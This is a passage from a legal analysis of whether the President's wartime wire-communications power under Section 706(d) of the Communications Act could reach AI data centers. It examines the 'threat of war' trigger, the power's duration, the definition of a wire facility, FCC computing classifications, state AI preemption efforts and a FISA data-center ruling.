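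One argument from the immigration cases would be harder for a company to use. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the 1798 Act requires a "foreign nation or government" and argues that the gang lacked the formal authority to act for Venezuela that privateers once had for their governments. Subsection (d) does not contain that phrase, so a company arguing that "war" implies an organized opponent would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of one word.

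A court would probably treat the meaning of "threat of war" as a legal question. The Supreme Court left judges free to interpret the Alien Enemies Act even in *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), a very deferential decision on which Ho relied. A court would then accept the President's facts unless they were plainly false, and would barely examine whether closing the cluster was necessary. The President would almost certainly win if the country was fighting Iran or if a foreign state had attacked the power grid. He would probably lose if he described only a dangerous American model, unless he could plausibly explain how it might lead to armed conflict.

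That forecast could change soon. Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reports that the Supreme Court has agreed to review a separate proclamation that declared an invasion at the southern border and restricted asylum. The justices could decide that case on immigration law alone. But if they rule on whether courts may question the claim of an invasion, their answer would probably also apply to a proclamation of a threat of war.

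### How long the power would last

The wire power can continue for up to six months after the war or threat ends, but subsection (d) does not specify who decides when that is. If the President had proclaimed a state of war with Iran in March 2026, the six months might have run from the April 7 ceasefire, ending the power on October 7, or from his May 1 letter, ending it on November 1. He could also have argued that the six months had not started because Iran remained a threat, and the renewed fighting in July would have strengthened that argument.

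Courts have generally left such questions to the President and Congress. In *Ludecke*, the Supreme Court let the government remove a German citizen under wartime powers three years after Germany's surrender, because the political branches had not yet ended the state of war. Congress avoided the same problem for Section 706 after the Second World War by choosing a date in 1947. The end of a threat of war would be even harder to date, since there may be no surrender or treaty to mark it. Six extra months could matter a great deal to an AI company, because its competitors might release a new generation of models in that time.

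Subsection (d) lets Congress set an earlier date for the power to end by concurrent resolution, which both houses must pass. The House committee noted that such a resolution "need not be sent to the President for his approval", and that Congress had used the same device in the Lend-Lease Act and the First War Powers Act of 1941.

The provision for a concurrent resolution is probably no longer valid. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a law that let either house of Congress overturn the Attorney General's decision to let a person facing deportation stay in the country. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but is not presented to the President. Weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling that struck down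 a legislative veto requiring action by both houses, so the problem extends to resolutions that both houses have passed.

A defender of subsection (d) could argue that the resolution only sets the end date of a power that Congress had granted for a limited time. The distinction is reasonable, but ending the power would cancel a President's orders and restore an owner's control of its property, the kind of legal change that *Chadha* covers. Congress would probably have to pass a joint resolution and, if the President vetoed it, override him by a two-thirds vote in each house.

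A company might respond that the whole power must fall if this check is invalid, because Congress would never have granted one without the other. It would probably lose that argument. Under a clause in the U.S. Code, if one provision of the Communications Act is invalid, the rest remains in effect. In *Chadha*, the Court relied on a similar clause to keep the rest of the immigration law. The likely result is that the President keeps the wire power and Congress loses the easy method it reserved in 1942 for ending that power.

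Congress still uses concurrent resolutions to put pressure on Presidents. The War Powers Resolution has a similar provision, which originally let Congress rein in military action without the majorities needed to override a veto (Just Security). In May 2026, a House member asked to schedule debate on a concurrent resolution directing the President to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran (Congressional Record, 2026). Such a vote can embarrass a President or show that he lacks support, but he could probably ignore a similar resolution about a closed AI cluster.

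The National Emergencies Act of 1976 would probably not restrict the President's use of the wire power. The Act applies when a President uses special powers that a statute grants during a national emergency. He must declare the emergency, identify the statutes he is relying on and renew the declaration every year. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, which it adopted in place of a concurrent resolution in 1985 because of *Chadha*. These rules probably apply to the radio power when a President bases its use on a national emergency. The wire power depends on a state or threat of war, so a President could argue that he need not declare a national emergency or renew his proclamation.

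A company could reply that a threat of war is always a national emergency in substance, and that Congress passed the 1976 Act to stop Presidents from keeping crisis powers indefinitely. But the Act deals mainly with declared national emergencies, and subsection (d) neither mentions nor requires one. The Act does require the President to keep a record of significant orders after Congress declares war, but it has no such requirement for a threat of war that he proclaims on his own.

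## What counts as a facility for wire communication

A facility for wire communication is probably any installation whose purpose is to carry messages by wire, whether or not its owner serves the public. The Communications Act supports this reading only indirectly, because it defines "wire communication" but not "facility". That definition is loose enough that a President could claim it covers any two machines joined by a cable. Two federal appeals courts have rejected similarly broad claims, although neither case involved the war powers.

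### The definition, phrase by phrase

Congress wrote the definition of "wire communication" in 1934 and has not changed its wording since. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 153*, covers "the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, along with the equipment and services that go with that transmission. A building can therefore qualify only because of how it serves transmission.

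The data that servers exchange are almost certainly "signals," the broadest term the government can rely on. A company could argue that the word excludes the numbers one machine sends to another, because courts often interpret a word in a list by its neighbors, and writing, pictures and sounds usually carry meaning to a person. But fire alarms already sent automatic signals over wires in 1934, and the phrase "of all kinds" weighs against a narrow reading.

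The transmission must run between "points of origin and reception". The Act sets no minimum distance between them and does not require a different person at each end. A telegram from New York to London has two such points, and so does a pulse that travels a meter between two machines in a rack. In ordinary speech, though, communication suggests more separation than that.

The definition also includes "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that go with the transmission. These words are broad enough to cover poles, switchboards, batteries and the messengers who delivered telegrams. Congress listed the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications as examples. The word "forwarding" helps the government argue that the definition covers some modern equipment, because a telegraph office that took down a message and sent it on did roughly what an email server does now.

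All of these items must be "incidental to such transmission", which is the main limit in the definition. Something incidental accompanies or serves a more important thing. A large hotel's telephone switchboard in 1942 was incidental to its guests' calls. The hotel itself was not, even though many calls began and ended there, because the calls, if anything, served the hotel.

The Act has no separate definition of "facility", and its definition of "station" covers only radio stations. That definition would make no sense for a telegraph office, but Congress made all the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". Elsewhere in the same list, "stations" means the telephones at the two ends of a long-distance call. A "station for wire communication" could therefore be a single telephone, so the wire power is not confined to the lines and exchanges between telephones. However, a telephone's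 purpose is communication, which is not true of most machines with a cable attached.

In ordinary English, a facility is something built or installed for a purpose, and it can be a building or a line. Subsection (d) lets the President close one and remove "its apparatus and equipment", so Congress probably had in mind a place with machines in it. Congress also wrote "facility or station *for* wire communication", which suggests that communication must be the place's purpose. It could have written "using" or "connected to" instead, which would have covered a hotel.

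The government could argue that a place housing incidental apparatus is a facility "for" wire communication, whatever else it houses, because the definition of wire communication includes such apparatus and a defined term normally brings its whole definition with it. This argument extends the definition twice, first from the transmission to the apparatus and then from the apparatus to the building around it. It would also make the hotel a communication facility again, which few judges would accept.

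### Three readings

These phrases allow at least three readings of "facility or station for wire communication". The readings differ on who must own the equipment and what it must do.

The carrier reading covers only networks that serve the public. It is based on the purpose of the Act, which created the FCC to give Americans a nationwide communication service at reasonable prices. The wording of Section 706 also supports it. Subsection (d) uses the same phrase for the facilities the President may close and for those whose FCC rules he may suspend, which suggests that Congress was thinking of regulated businesses. Subsection (f), as printed in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, mentions stocks and bonds issued by a "communication system", a term that would not normally describe a hotel or factory that issues stock.

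The transmission reading covers any equipment whose purpose is to move messages between places, no matter who owns it or whether the sender is a telephone company, a bank or a university. This reading relies on the word "for" and on the requirement that equipment be incidental to a transmission. Under it, communication has its ordinary meaning of sending something somewhere else.

The literal reading gives each word its widest dictionary meaning, so it covers anything that sends signals over a cable, including chips in the same room. Electrical pulses count as signals, and short cables qualify because the definition sets no minimum distance. "Any facility" then means any place where such pulses travel.

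Four ordinary examples show how far the readings diverge.

| Example | Carrier reading | Transmission reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchange | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Private fiber line between two offices of one company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Home computer | Not covered | Its network connection at most | Covered |
| Server | Covered only as part of a public network | Depends on its job | Covered |

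A telephone exchange clearly qualifies because all it does is connect calls, and it does so for the public. A private fiber line does not qualify under the carrier reading, because its owner sells no communication service, but it does under the other two, because it carries messages between places.

A home computer sends and receives messages, but it also stores photographs and runs games and tax software. On the transmission reading, the part that connects it to the network probably qualifies, and the rest does not. On the literal reading, the whole machine qualifies even without an internet connection, because a cable carries signals from the computer to its screen.

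A server is harder to classify because the word describes a type of computer rather than a use. A server that receives email and passes it on does the work of a telegraph office. A server that calculates a company's payroll also receives data and returns results by wire, but its purpose is the calculation. The transmission reading would probably include only the email server, while the literal reading would include both.

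### Why the literal reading is too broad

The literal reading would have been very broad even in 1942. An electric doorbell sends a signal by wire from the porch to the kitchen, so on this reading a house with a doorbell would have been a facility for wire communication, and the President could have closed it. Today the reading would cover nearly every home, hospital, factory and car in the country, because they contain machines that exchange signals over cables.

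The phrase "any facility" is broad, and government lawyers could answer that Congress meant to give a wartime President wide discretion and trusted him not to close houses because they have doorbells. But when Congress extended the radio power to navigational devices in 1951, it set a minimum range of five miles, so it is hard to believe that the same section already let the President close any place with a signal cable.

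The leading decision on "incidental to" concerned the FCC's 2003 rules for a "broadcast flag", a code in a digital broadcast that could stop a receiver from redistributing the program. The FCC feared that viewers would share digital broadcasts over the internet and that studios would then keep their best programs off free television. The rules required televisions, computers and other devices able to receive digital broadcasts to recognize the flag if they were made on or after July 1, 2005. Nine groups representing libraries and consumers challenged the rules.

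No provision of the Act specifically authorized the rules, so the FCC relied on its general authority over communication by wire and radio. It argued that the definitions of both terms include all apparatus associated with the "overall circuit of messages sent and received". A television is part of that circuit, so on this theory the FCC could regulate what the television did with a program after receiving it.

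The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this theory in 2005. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Harry Edwards called it a "completely implausible construction" of the Act. He wrote that the definitions include only apparatus that are incidental to transmission, and that the flag had no effect until the broadcast was over. The court held that the FCC's general authority covers receiving equipment, at most, "while those apparatus are engaged in communication".

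Edwards also quoted an objection that the electronics company Philips had made to the FCC. Philips argued that if the agency's theory were right, the FCC would already have full authority over consumer electronics and computers, and Congress would not have needed to pass separate laws about particular devices. Congress had passed such laws in 1962, when it let the FCC require televisions to receive every broadcast channel, and in 1982, when it let the FCC set standards to protect home electronics from radio interference. Edwards treated both laws as evidence that the definitions had never covered the devices themselves.

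An AI company could use the decision almost directly. A question reaches a server by wire, and that transmission ends. The server then computes an answer and sends it back in a new transmission. The company would argue that, during the computation, the server is like a television after the program has finished.

The government could distinguish the case because Section 706(d) is a specific grant of power. The FCC had no specific provision to rely on, and Edwards said that this called for great caution. But subsection (d) depends on the same definition that Edwards interpreted, which weakens the distinction. Edwards also ruled against the FCC at a time when courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of the statute it administers, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

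Edwards asked whether a device was communicating when the rule took effect. The government's better argument is that a busy server sends and receives data almost constantly, so there may be no moment when it is not communicating. The company would answer that the flag rules failed because they controlled how a program was handled after it arrived, and that an order aimed at a computation likewise controls how data is handled after it arrives. But a closure order stops everything, including the transmissions. *American Library* does not settle whether the President may close a machine that is constantly both computing and communicating.

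Congress defined radio communication in nearly the same words as wire communication, and Edwards interpreted the two definitions together. A broad meaning of "incidental" would therefore also expand the radio power, which has a much looser trigger. In a LawAI memorandum, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock (2024) ranks the radio power among the "somewhat less promising" legal tools for overseeing advanced AI. The radio power would be a much stronger tool if every apparatus in the overall circuit counted as part of a radio station.

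An earlier case concerned objects that affect communication without taking part in it. In February 1972, a group of Chicago television viewers complained to the FCC that the planned Sears Tower would cause "multiple ghost images" on screens across the area. They wanted the agency to stop construction, if necessary, until the owner had protected their reception. The FCC replied that it had no jurisdiction over the building, and the viewers appealed.

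In *Illinois Citizens Committee for Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission*, Swygert (1972), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the theory that the Act covers every activity that substantially affects communications. That theory would have extended the Act to activities that involved no transmission and were not even "remotely electronic in nature", and it would have drawn the FCC into local building regulation. He concluded that the Act's sections on coverage and definitions "refer only to transmission facilities".

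That phrase favors the transmission reading, but the government could fairly call it loose language from an easy case. A skyscraper, unlike a data center, sends no signals, so Swygert had no reason to decide which electronic machines count as transmission facilities. The case is more useful for deciding whether something counts as a facility because a network depends on it. Telephone networks need electricity and could fail if a power plant shut down, but on Swygert's reasoning this would not make the plant a facility for wire communication. A telephone exchange's own backup batteries are different because their only purpose is to keep calls going.

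### Why the carrier reading is too narrow

Limiting the term to carriers' facilities would exclude doorbells, but it adds a requirement that Congress did not write. The definition of wire communication does not mention carriers, customers, payment or the public. Subsection (d) does not mention carriers either, although the priority power does.

The Act's definition of a carrier supports the same reading. It covers a person who acts as a "common carrier for hire" in wire or radio communication between states or with other countries. If only carriers could engage in wire communication, the quoted words would add nothing. Congress evidently thought that some people communicated by wire without being carriers, as any company with a private telegraph line did in 1934.

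Congress has also explicitly tied equipment to carriers elsewhere in the Act. In 1996 it defined "telecommunications equipment" as equipment that a carrier uses to provide its services, and "customer premises equipment" as devices that people other than carriers use on their own premises to originate, route or terminate telecommunications. Congress wrote the wire power in 1942, so these later definitions are weak evidence of what it meant then. But they make it harder to argue that "facility for wire communication" means only carriers' equipment.

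The history of cable television is another difficulty. Swygert recounts that the FCC at first disclaimed authority over cable systems because they were neither broadcasters nor carriers. It later asserted that authority, and in 1968 the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Southwestern Cable*, relying on the Act's application to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio". A business could therefore fall within the Act without being a carrier.

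The wording of subsection (d) also gives no basis for a broader version of the carrier reading that covers any network open to the public, including cable television. This version would fit *Southwestern Cable* and most of the known wartime orders, but it conflicts with House Report 1546, in which the committee justified the wire power partly by citing lines owned by companies in other businesses.

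The argument from FCC rules is also weaker than it looks. The President may suspend the rules "applicable to any or all facilities or stations for wire communication", which implies that some wire facilities are subject to FCC rules, but not that all of them are. Similarly, if a law let a mayor suspend the parking rules for any vehicle and also tow any vehicle, the mayor could tow a bicycle even if no parking rule applied to it.

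The transmission reading therefore fits the text best, but it leaves unclear how to treat places that do more than one job. A court could ask what the whole place is mainly for, which would put a hotel, including its switchboard, outside the statute. Or it could divide the place, so that the President could close the switchboard and leave the hotel open. Dividing it seems closer to the statute, since the definition lists "apparatus" separately from "facilities" and requires each to be incidental to transmission. The main-purpose test would be simpler to apply, but a company could use it to put an important telephone exchange beyond the President's reach by moving the exchange into a corner of a large factory.

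### Whether the communication must cross a state line

The Act has a geographical limit that might narrow the President's power over wire communication. Under govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 152*, the Act applies to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio" and to people in the United States who engage in it. Interstate communication generally means communication from one state to another. A company could argue that this limit governs every later section, including Section 706, and that the President therefore could not close a network whose messages never left Texas.

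The wording of Section 706 suggests that subsection (d) also covers facilities that serve only one state. Subsection (b), on physically obstructing communications in wartime, applies to "interstate or foreign communication". Those words would be unnecessary if the Act's opening sections already limited everything after them to such communication. Subsection (d) omits them. Its only mention of territory, in the clause on suspending FCC rules, refers to facilities "within the jurisdiction of the United States", which includes facilities that serve only one state.

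The Supreme Court rejected a similar limit on the neighboring section 605, which then banned intercepting and divulging "any communication" without the sender's permission. In 1939 the federal appeals court in New York considered whether prosecutors could use intercepted intrastate telephone calls as evidence. It reasoned in *United States v. Weiss* (vLex) that the Act's opening sections seemed to limit section 605 to interstate and foreign messages. The government argued that an earlier ruling against wiretap evidence should not extend to intrastate communications, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report.

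The government lost in *Weiss v. United States* (1939), where the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 605 protected intrastate calls as well as interstate ones, at least over wires that carried both. The Fifth Circuit followed *Weiss* in *Sidney J. Massicot v. United States* (1959), when it refused to set aside the sentence of a man whose indictment concerned an intrastate message.

*Weiss* came two years before Congress drafted the wire power, so members of Congress who wrote "any facility" in the next section of the Act could expect courts to read "any" just as broadly. The precedent is imperfect because a telephone company could not easily protect interstate calls while leaving local calls on the same wires exposed, whereas a private line that never carried an interstate message would be a harder case.

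A separate provision, section 152(b), keeps the Act from applying to the facilities that carriers use for intrastate service. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court has interpreted the provision as limiting both where the Act's own rules apply and how far the FCC can extend its authority beyond them. A local telephone company could therefore cite it against an order from the President, but most AI companies could not, because it protects only carriers.

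There is good reason to doubt that section 152(b) limits the wire power even for carriers. The section also excludes most carriers that reach other states solely by connecting to another company's network. A footnote in the FCC's *The Communications Act of 1934 with Amendments and Index Thereto* (1971) shows that this exclusion was already in the Act in 1942. Many small independent telephone companies relied on the Bell System in this way for long-distance calls. The House committee had named the several thousand independents as a reason for the new power. If section 152(b) applied to subsection (d), the President could not have closed many of the exchanges that most concerned the committee.

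The dispute would make little difference for most data centers, because they exchange data with customers in other states and abroad. Separating the local traffic from the rest would often be impossible. Courts have let the FCC override state rules when it could not separate the two kinds of traffic and the state rules would have defeated a valid federal policy. A judge would probably take an equally practical view of a wartime order.

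Section 152(a)'s interstate limit could matter more for an isolated system, such as a cluster in one building with no outside connection. It could also weaken the literal reading. That reading would let the government treat traffic between two chips as wire communication, but traffic that never leaves the room is plainly not interstate. If the limit binds Section 706, the government would have to rely on messages sent over the data center's outside lines and explain why chips that do not carry those messages are incidental to sending them.

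## How communications law separates computing from transmission

For more than fifty years, the FCC has treated moving data and processing data as different activities and has reserved its heaviest regulation for companies that move data. AI companies mostly sell processing, so this history is their best evidence that communications law does not cover their computers. It isn't decisive, because a service can count as processing and still involve wire communication. In the closest ruling on a data center, the surveillance courts ruled for the company in 2022 and 2023. Congress then widened the law behind that ruling, but the law has since lapsed.

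### The Computer Inquiries

In the 1960s, businesses began renting time on distant mainframe computers over telephone lines, much as they now rent cloud servers. Meanwhile, telephone and telegraph companies were using computers to route messages, and the two industries soon came into conflict. Bunker-Ramo, which supplied brokers with stock prices by computer, wanted to let them send each other messages through the same system. Western Union and AT&T refused to lease it lines for this because they considered switching other people's messages a carrier's business.

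In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings, known as the Computer Inquiries, to decide which computer services it should regulate. In its 1971 decision, it chose to regulate message-switching, in which a computer passes on a message without altering the content, but not data processing, in which a computer stores, retrieves, sorts or calculates. For services that did both, the FCC asked which function was incidental to the other. Under that test, a payroll service that sent its results to branch offices would have counted as data processing, and a telegraph service that kept copies of messages would have counted as communication.

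The 1971 test is useful to an AI company because the Act's definition of wire communication also depends on whether one thing is "incidental" to another. The cables in an AI data center exist so that the chips can compute, and the FCC in 1971 would almost certainly have called the whole operation data processing.

But the FCC abandoned the test in 1980, at the end of the second inquiry. By then computers had spread into telephone exchanges and customers' terminals, and the FCC could not predictably classify mixed services case by case. A court that asked what a data center is mainly for might have the same trouble, though it would have only one site to classify.

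The FCC replaced the test with two new categories. A basic service carries the customer's information unchanged. An enhanced service uses a computer to act on the content or format of what the customer sends, gives the customer different information, or lets the customer interact with stored information. A chatbot does all three. In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC changed the conditions under which telephone companies could sell enhanced services but kept the two categories.

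### What the courts made of the distinction

The FCC wrote the first inquiry's rules mainly for telephone companies that wanted to sell computing. It feared these companies would neglect their telephone service or make telephone customers pay for the computing business. It required all but the smallest carriers to sell data processing only through a separate company with its own accounts, officers, staff and computers.

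In *GTE Service Corp. v. FCC* (1973), the federal appeals court in New York upheld that requirement because it protected the telephone service that the FCC was responsible for. The court struck down two other rules, one barring a carrier from buying data processing from its own affiliate and one barring the affiliate from using the carrier's name. In the court's view, these rules protected competition among data processing companies, an industry the FCC was not responsible for.

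The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the second inquiry in *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. FCC* (1982) (*CCIA*). Industry rivals and state regulators argued, among other things, that the FCC could not release enhanced services from the rules for carriers. The court upheld the FCC and also let it use its general authority over wire communication to make AT&T sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, because AT&T might otherwise shift the costs to telephone customers.

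An AI company would cite both cases for the principle that communications law reaches computing only where communications need protection. In each, the court approved a restriction on a carrier's computing business to protect the carrier's telephone customers. Closing a data center to stop a training run would not protect anyone's telephone service.

The government has two decent replies. First, the FCC left data processing alone in 1971 largely because it thought the market was competitive, and a regulator's choice not to use a power is weak evidence of the wartime powers Congress gave the President. Second, the FCC maintained in 1980 that enhanced services fell within its general authority because they sent signals over the interstate network, and *CCIA* accepted enough of that position to uphold the subsidiary rule. The government can therefore cite an official view that some computing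 services are communication by wire.

### The 1996 categories

Congress wrote the distinction into the Communications Act in 1996 under new names. "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers customers a capability to create, store, process, change or retrieve information "via telecommunications".

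| Source | Moving data | Processing data |
|---|---|---|
| First Computer Inquiry (1971) | Message-switching | Data processing |
| Second Computer Inquiry (1980) | Basic service | Enhanced service |
| Telecommunications Act of 1996 | Telecommunications service | Information service |

A company that sells telecommunications to the public is a carrier under Title II of the Act, which lets the FCC regulate its prices and practices. Information services fall under Title I, which gives the FCC general authority but few specific powers.

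A chatbot closely fits the definition of an information service, since it generates and transforms information for people who reach it over a network. A cloud company that rents out AI chips also offers a capability for processing information. Training fits the definition less well, because a company that trains a model on its own chips is not offering a capability to anyone. During training, it may be providing neither an information service nor a telecommunications service. Title II would then not apply, but that would not settle whether Section 706 does, because Section 706 does not mention services to customers.

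The 1996 definition of an information service excludes computing that a company uses "for the management, control, or operation of a telecommunications system". A model that routes calls or balances traffic for a telephone company is therefore classed with the network it runs. The servers running such a model are incidental to transmission in the ordinary sense, so they would be the easiest target for a President who wanted to reach AI through the wire power, but they are a very small part of the AI industry.

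### The Sixth Circuit's ruling on broadband

For two decades, the main fight over these categories was about internet access. The Obama administration's FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality rules. The first Trump administration reclassified it as an information service, and the Biden administration restored the telecommunications classification in 2024. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the 2024 order (*In re MCP No. 185*).

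The FCC had argued that internet providers only move data, while companies such as Netflix and Google process it at the other end. The court, which no longer had to defer to the agency, held that broadband providers themselves offer an information service under the 1996 definition because they give customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere.

Edge providers are companies that supply content and services over the network rather than the connection itself. In *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), Arizona, California, Colorado and 20 other jurisdictions quote the court's remark that "everyone agrees" that edge providers offer an information service, and argue that AI chatbots do too.

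In a case about the wire power, the Sixth Circuit's ruling would help the government more than AI companies, even though it puts those companies firmly on the processing side. Under the ruling, an internet provider sells an information service, yet its lines and switches are clearly facilities for wire communication. The information-service label therefore cannot show that a company's equipment lies outside the wire power.

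### Whether an information service can involve wire communication

Congress defined wire communication in 1934 to mark the outer boundary of the whole statute. It added the 1996 categories to decide who would face the duties of a carrier. Unlike the definition of telecommunications, the definition of wire communication does not require that the information arrive unchanged.

Courts have generally assumed that an information service can fall within the older definition of communication by wire or radio. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court let the FCC classify cable internet access as an information service and noted that the agency could still impose duties on providers under Title I, which presupposes that the service is communication by wire or radio. Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire when it challenged the FCC's authority over its handling of internet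 traffic, but it still won in 2010 because the FCC could not link its order to any specific power.

Harold Feld, a communications lawyer, makes the same distinction in Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* He writes that broadband is not telecommunications but still offers "communications", which brings it within the FCC's broad general jurisdiction. Feld is arguing against federal power over AI, so the government could quote this point as a concession.

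Feld also makes the more surprising claim that AI may no longer be an information service. By definition, such a service reaches people "via telecommunications", so if broadband is not telecommunications, nothing that runs over broadband can qualify. This argument is probably wrong. The Sixth Circuit classified broadband itself as an information service, so it must have found some telecommunications underneath, and it treated edge providers as information services in the same opinion. Even if Feld were right, an AI company would gain little under Section 706, because falling outside all the 1996 categories would not take it out of the 1934 definition.

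An AI company therefore needs a narrower argument than "we are an information service". Its best one is that Congress in 1996 separated the capability an information service offers from the "telecommunications" by which people reach it. A user's question and the data center's answer both travel as wire communication, and Section 706 could plausibly reach the equipment that sends and receives them. The computation in between is the capability, which Congress described as coming *via* a transmission. This matches the reasoning in *American Library Association* about televisions that had finished receiving a program.

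The comparison with internet providers has the same weakness for the government. Comcast's internet service was communication by wire because Comcast carried other people's data on its own network. A company that runs a model and reaches its users over someone else's network might only be using wire communication, as a bank does when it takes orders by telephone.

### The dispute over state AI laws

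Since 2025 the government has been testing how far the Communications Act applies to AI. The Trump administration wants to displace state AI laws, and the FCC is one of the few agencies that can override state law in a field related to AI. The dispute does not involve Section 706's war powers, but it has produced the fullest public argument so far about whether the Act covers AI.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Act. In September the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). He relied on section 253, which bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing a "telecommunications service". Carr paraphrased the section as letting the FCC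 step in when a state obstructs "modern infrastructure".

On September 30 the FCC released a notice about removing barriers to wireline networks. The legal blog Regulatory Oversight reports that in a single sentence of the notice, the FCC asked whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit wireline service, given AI's growing role in communications. In a companion notice on wireless networks, the FCC asked commenters for legal theories to support its authority, which suggests that it did not yet have a firm one.

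President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that section 6 of the order instructs the FCC to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws. The likely targets were California's and New York's transparency laws for the most advanced models. The order did not identify any statute that would support such a standard. The next day, Carr said the FCC would begin the proceeding, according to Roy (2025) in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*.

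Some critics of using the FCC to preempt state AI laws want those laws gone. Lawrence Spiwak, who runs the Phoenix Center, a policy institute, favors a single national framework for AI, but in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* he thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed. Section 253 removes barriers to entering the telecommunications business, while AI is a general-purpose technology. He warns that stretching the Act to cover AI could vastly expand the FCC's powers, which most opponents of state regulation would strongly oppose.

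Spiwak also discusses a Supreme Court decision that bears on the wire power, though he had no reason to pursue the connection. Section 253 protects the ability of "any entity" to provide telecommunications. Missouri had restricted its cities from entering the business, and the cities argued that they were entities. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court held that "any entity" did not include a state's own subdivisions. An AI company could cite *Nixon* to show that "any" in the Communications Act does not always carry its full literal meaning, and argue that it need not in "any facility." The government would answer that the Court was protecting the states' control over their cities, which is not at issue when the President closes a private data center. It would rely instead on *Weiss*, where the Court read "any communication" broadly in the section next to the war powers.

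Feld replies to Carr that an agency can displace state law only where it has power to regulate. The FCC gave up its direct authority over broadband in 2018, and the Sixth Circuit has since made that decision hard to reverse. Feld argues that AI is even further from the FCC's authority because it does not offer telecommunications or even run over a network that does. He adds that the *American Library Association* decision prevents the FCC from relying on its general authority instead.

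Bullock notes that the FCC had never claimed significant authority over any aspect of AI development. He also thinks courts have become much less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. The same objection could apply to a President using Section 706, although Congress expressly gave the President power over wire communications and gave nobody express power over AI models.

The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia filed their comments on December 17. They describe AI as a form of software, which the FCC has never tried to regulate, and AI technologies as "users of telecommunications". They also point out that the notice did not define AI. If authority over wireline service extended to everything that uses AI, they argue, the FCC could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations.

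That phrase would strongly support an AI company challenging an order under the wire power. But the attorneys general also quote a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, which described the FCC's Title I authority as covering matters "incidental" to communication by wire. Although they cite the decision as a limit, the government would cite it to show that the Act extends beyond the transmission itself, and the argument would return to what "incidental" means.

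Trade groups took the other side. INCOMPAS, which represents communications and technology companies, urged the FCC to look "beyond physical construction to encompass AI-related restrictions". Its examples included fraud detection, customer service and call routing. Call routing is part of running a network, but an automated customer service agent is just software that a telephone company uses. The attorneys general accused such commenters of confusing the two. Few seem to have discussed the risk to companies that want the FCC to override state AI laws. The more closely they tie AI to wireline service to win federal protection from the states, the more they support the argument of a President who wants to call an AI facility part of the wire network.

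EPIC (2026) reports that it joined two other advocacy groups in opposing the wireline proposal on December 18, and that it filed similar comments of its own on January 15. The FCC does not appear to have displaced any state AI law, and it is unclear whether it opened the separate proceeding the President ordered.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on November 29, lists the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. The Federal Trade Commission proposed the statement, voting in July to seek comment on a theory based on consumer protection law. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace some state rules, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand. If Congress passes this bill or a similar one,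 the FCC may never have to defend Carr's theory in court.

Despite a direct presidential instruction and a sympathetic chairman, the FCC has gone about a year without producing a legal basis for regulating AI models. This is mild evidence against a broad reading of the Act. However, the FCC was looking for authority to write rules and override states, and the President needs neither to use the wire power. A court could hold that the FCC has no power over AI and still let the President close a data center's communication equipment in a war.

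### The surveillance courts' ruling

The decision that comes closest to addressing a data center concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That section let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. American companies that received a directive had to help, but the government could send one only to an "electronic communication service provider".

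In 2022 a company asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, to excuse it from part of a directive. In August 2023 the government published redacted versions of the court's opinion and a later appeal ruling, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023). The redactions hide the company's name and what it did, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that it was a data center.

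FISA then listed four main kinds of provider: telecommunications carriers, as the Communications Act defines them; services that give users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications"; remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing; and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or storage. The company accepted that it was a provider for one of its two categories of service but denied it for the other. The government relied on the second definition and, failing that, on the catch-all fourth.

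Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with the company. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022), he decided he had to examine each service separately. Earlier courts had likewise treated companies that run email alongside other products as communication providers for the email only. In a partly redacted passage, he considered it "practically certain" that the material at issue would count as electronic or wire communications. The disputed service still fell outside the definition because it did not itself give users the ability to communicate.

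Contreras compared the service to a smartphone. Courts had held that a phone does not provide a communication service merely because it lets its owner use one. Services that had qualified included internet access, message storage and the operation of networks that carried users' messages. The company's role was much more limited, though the redactions hide how it was limited.

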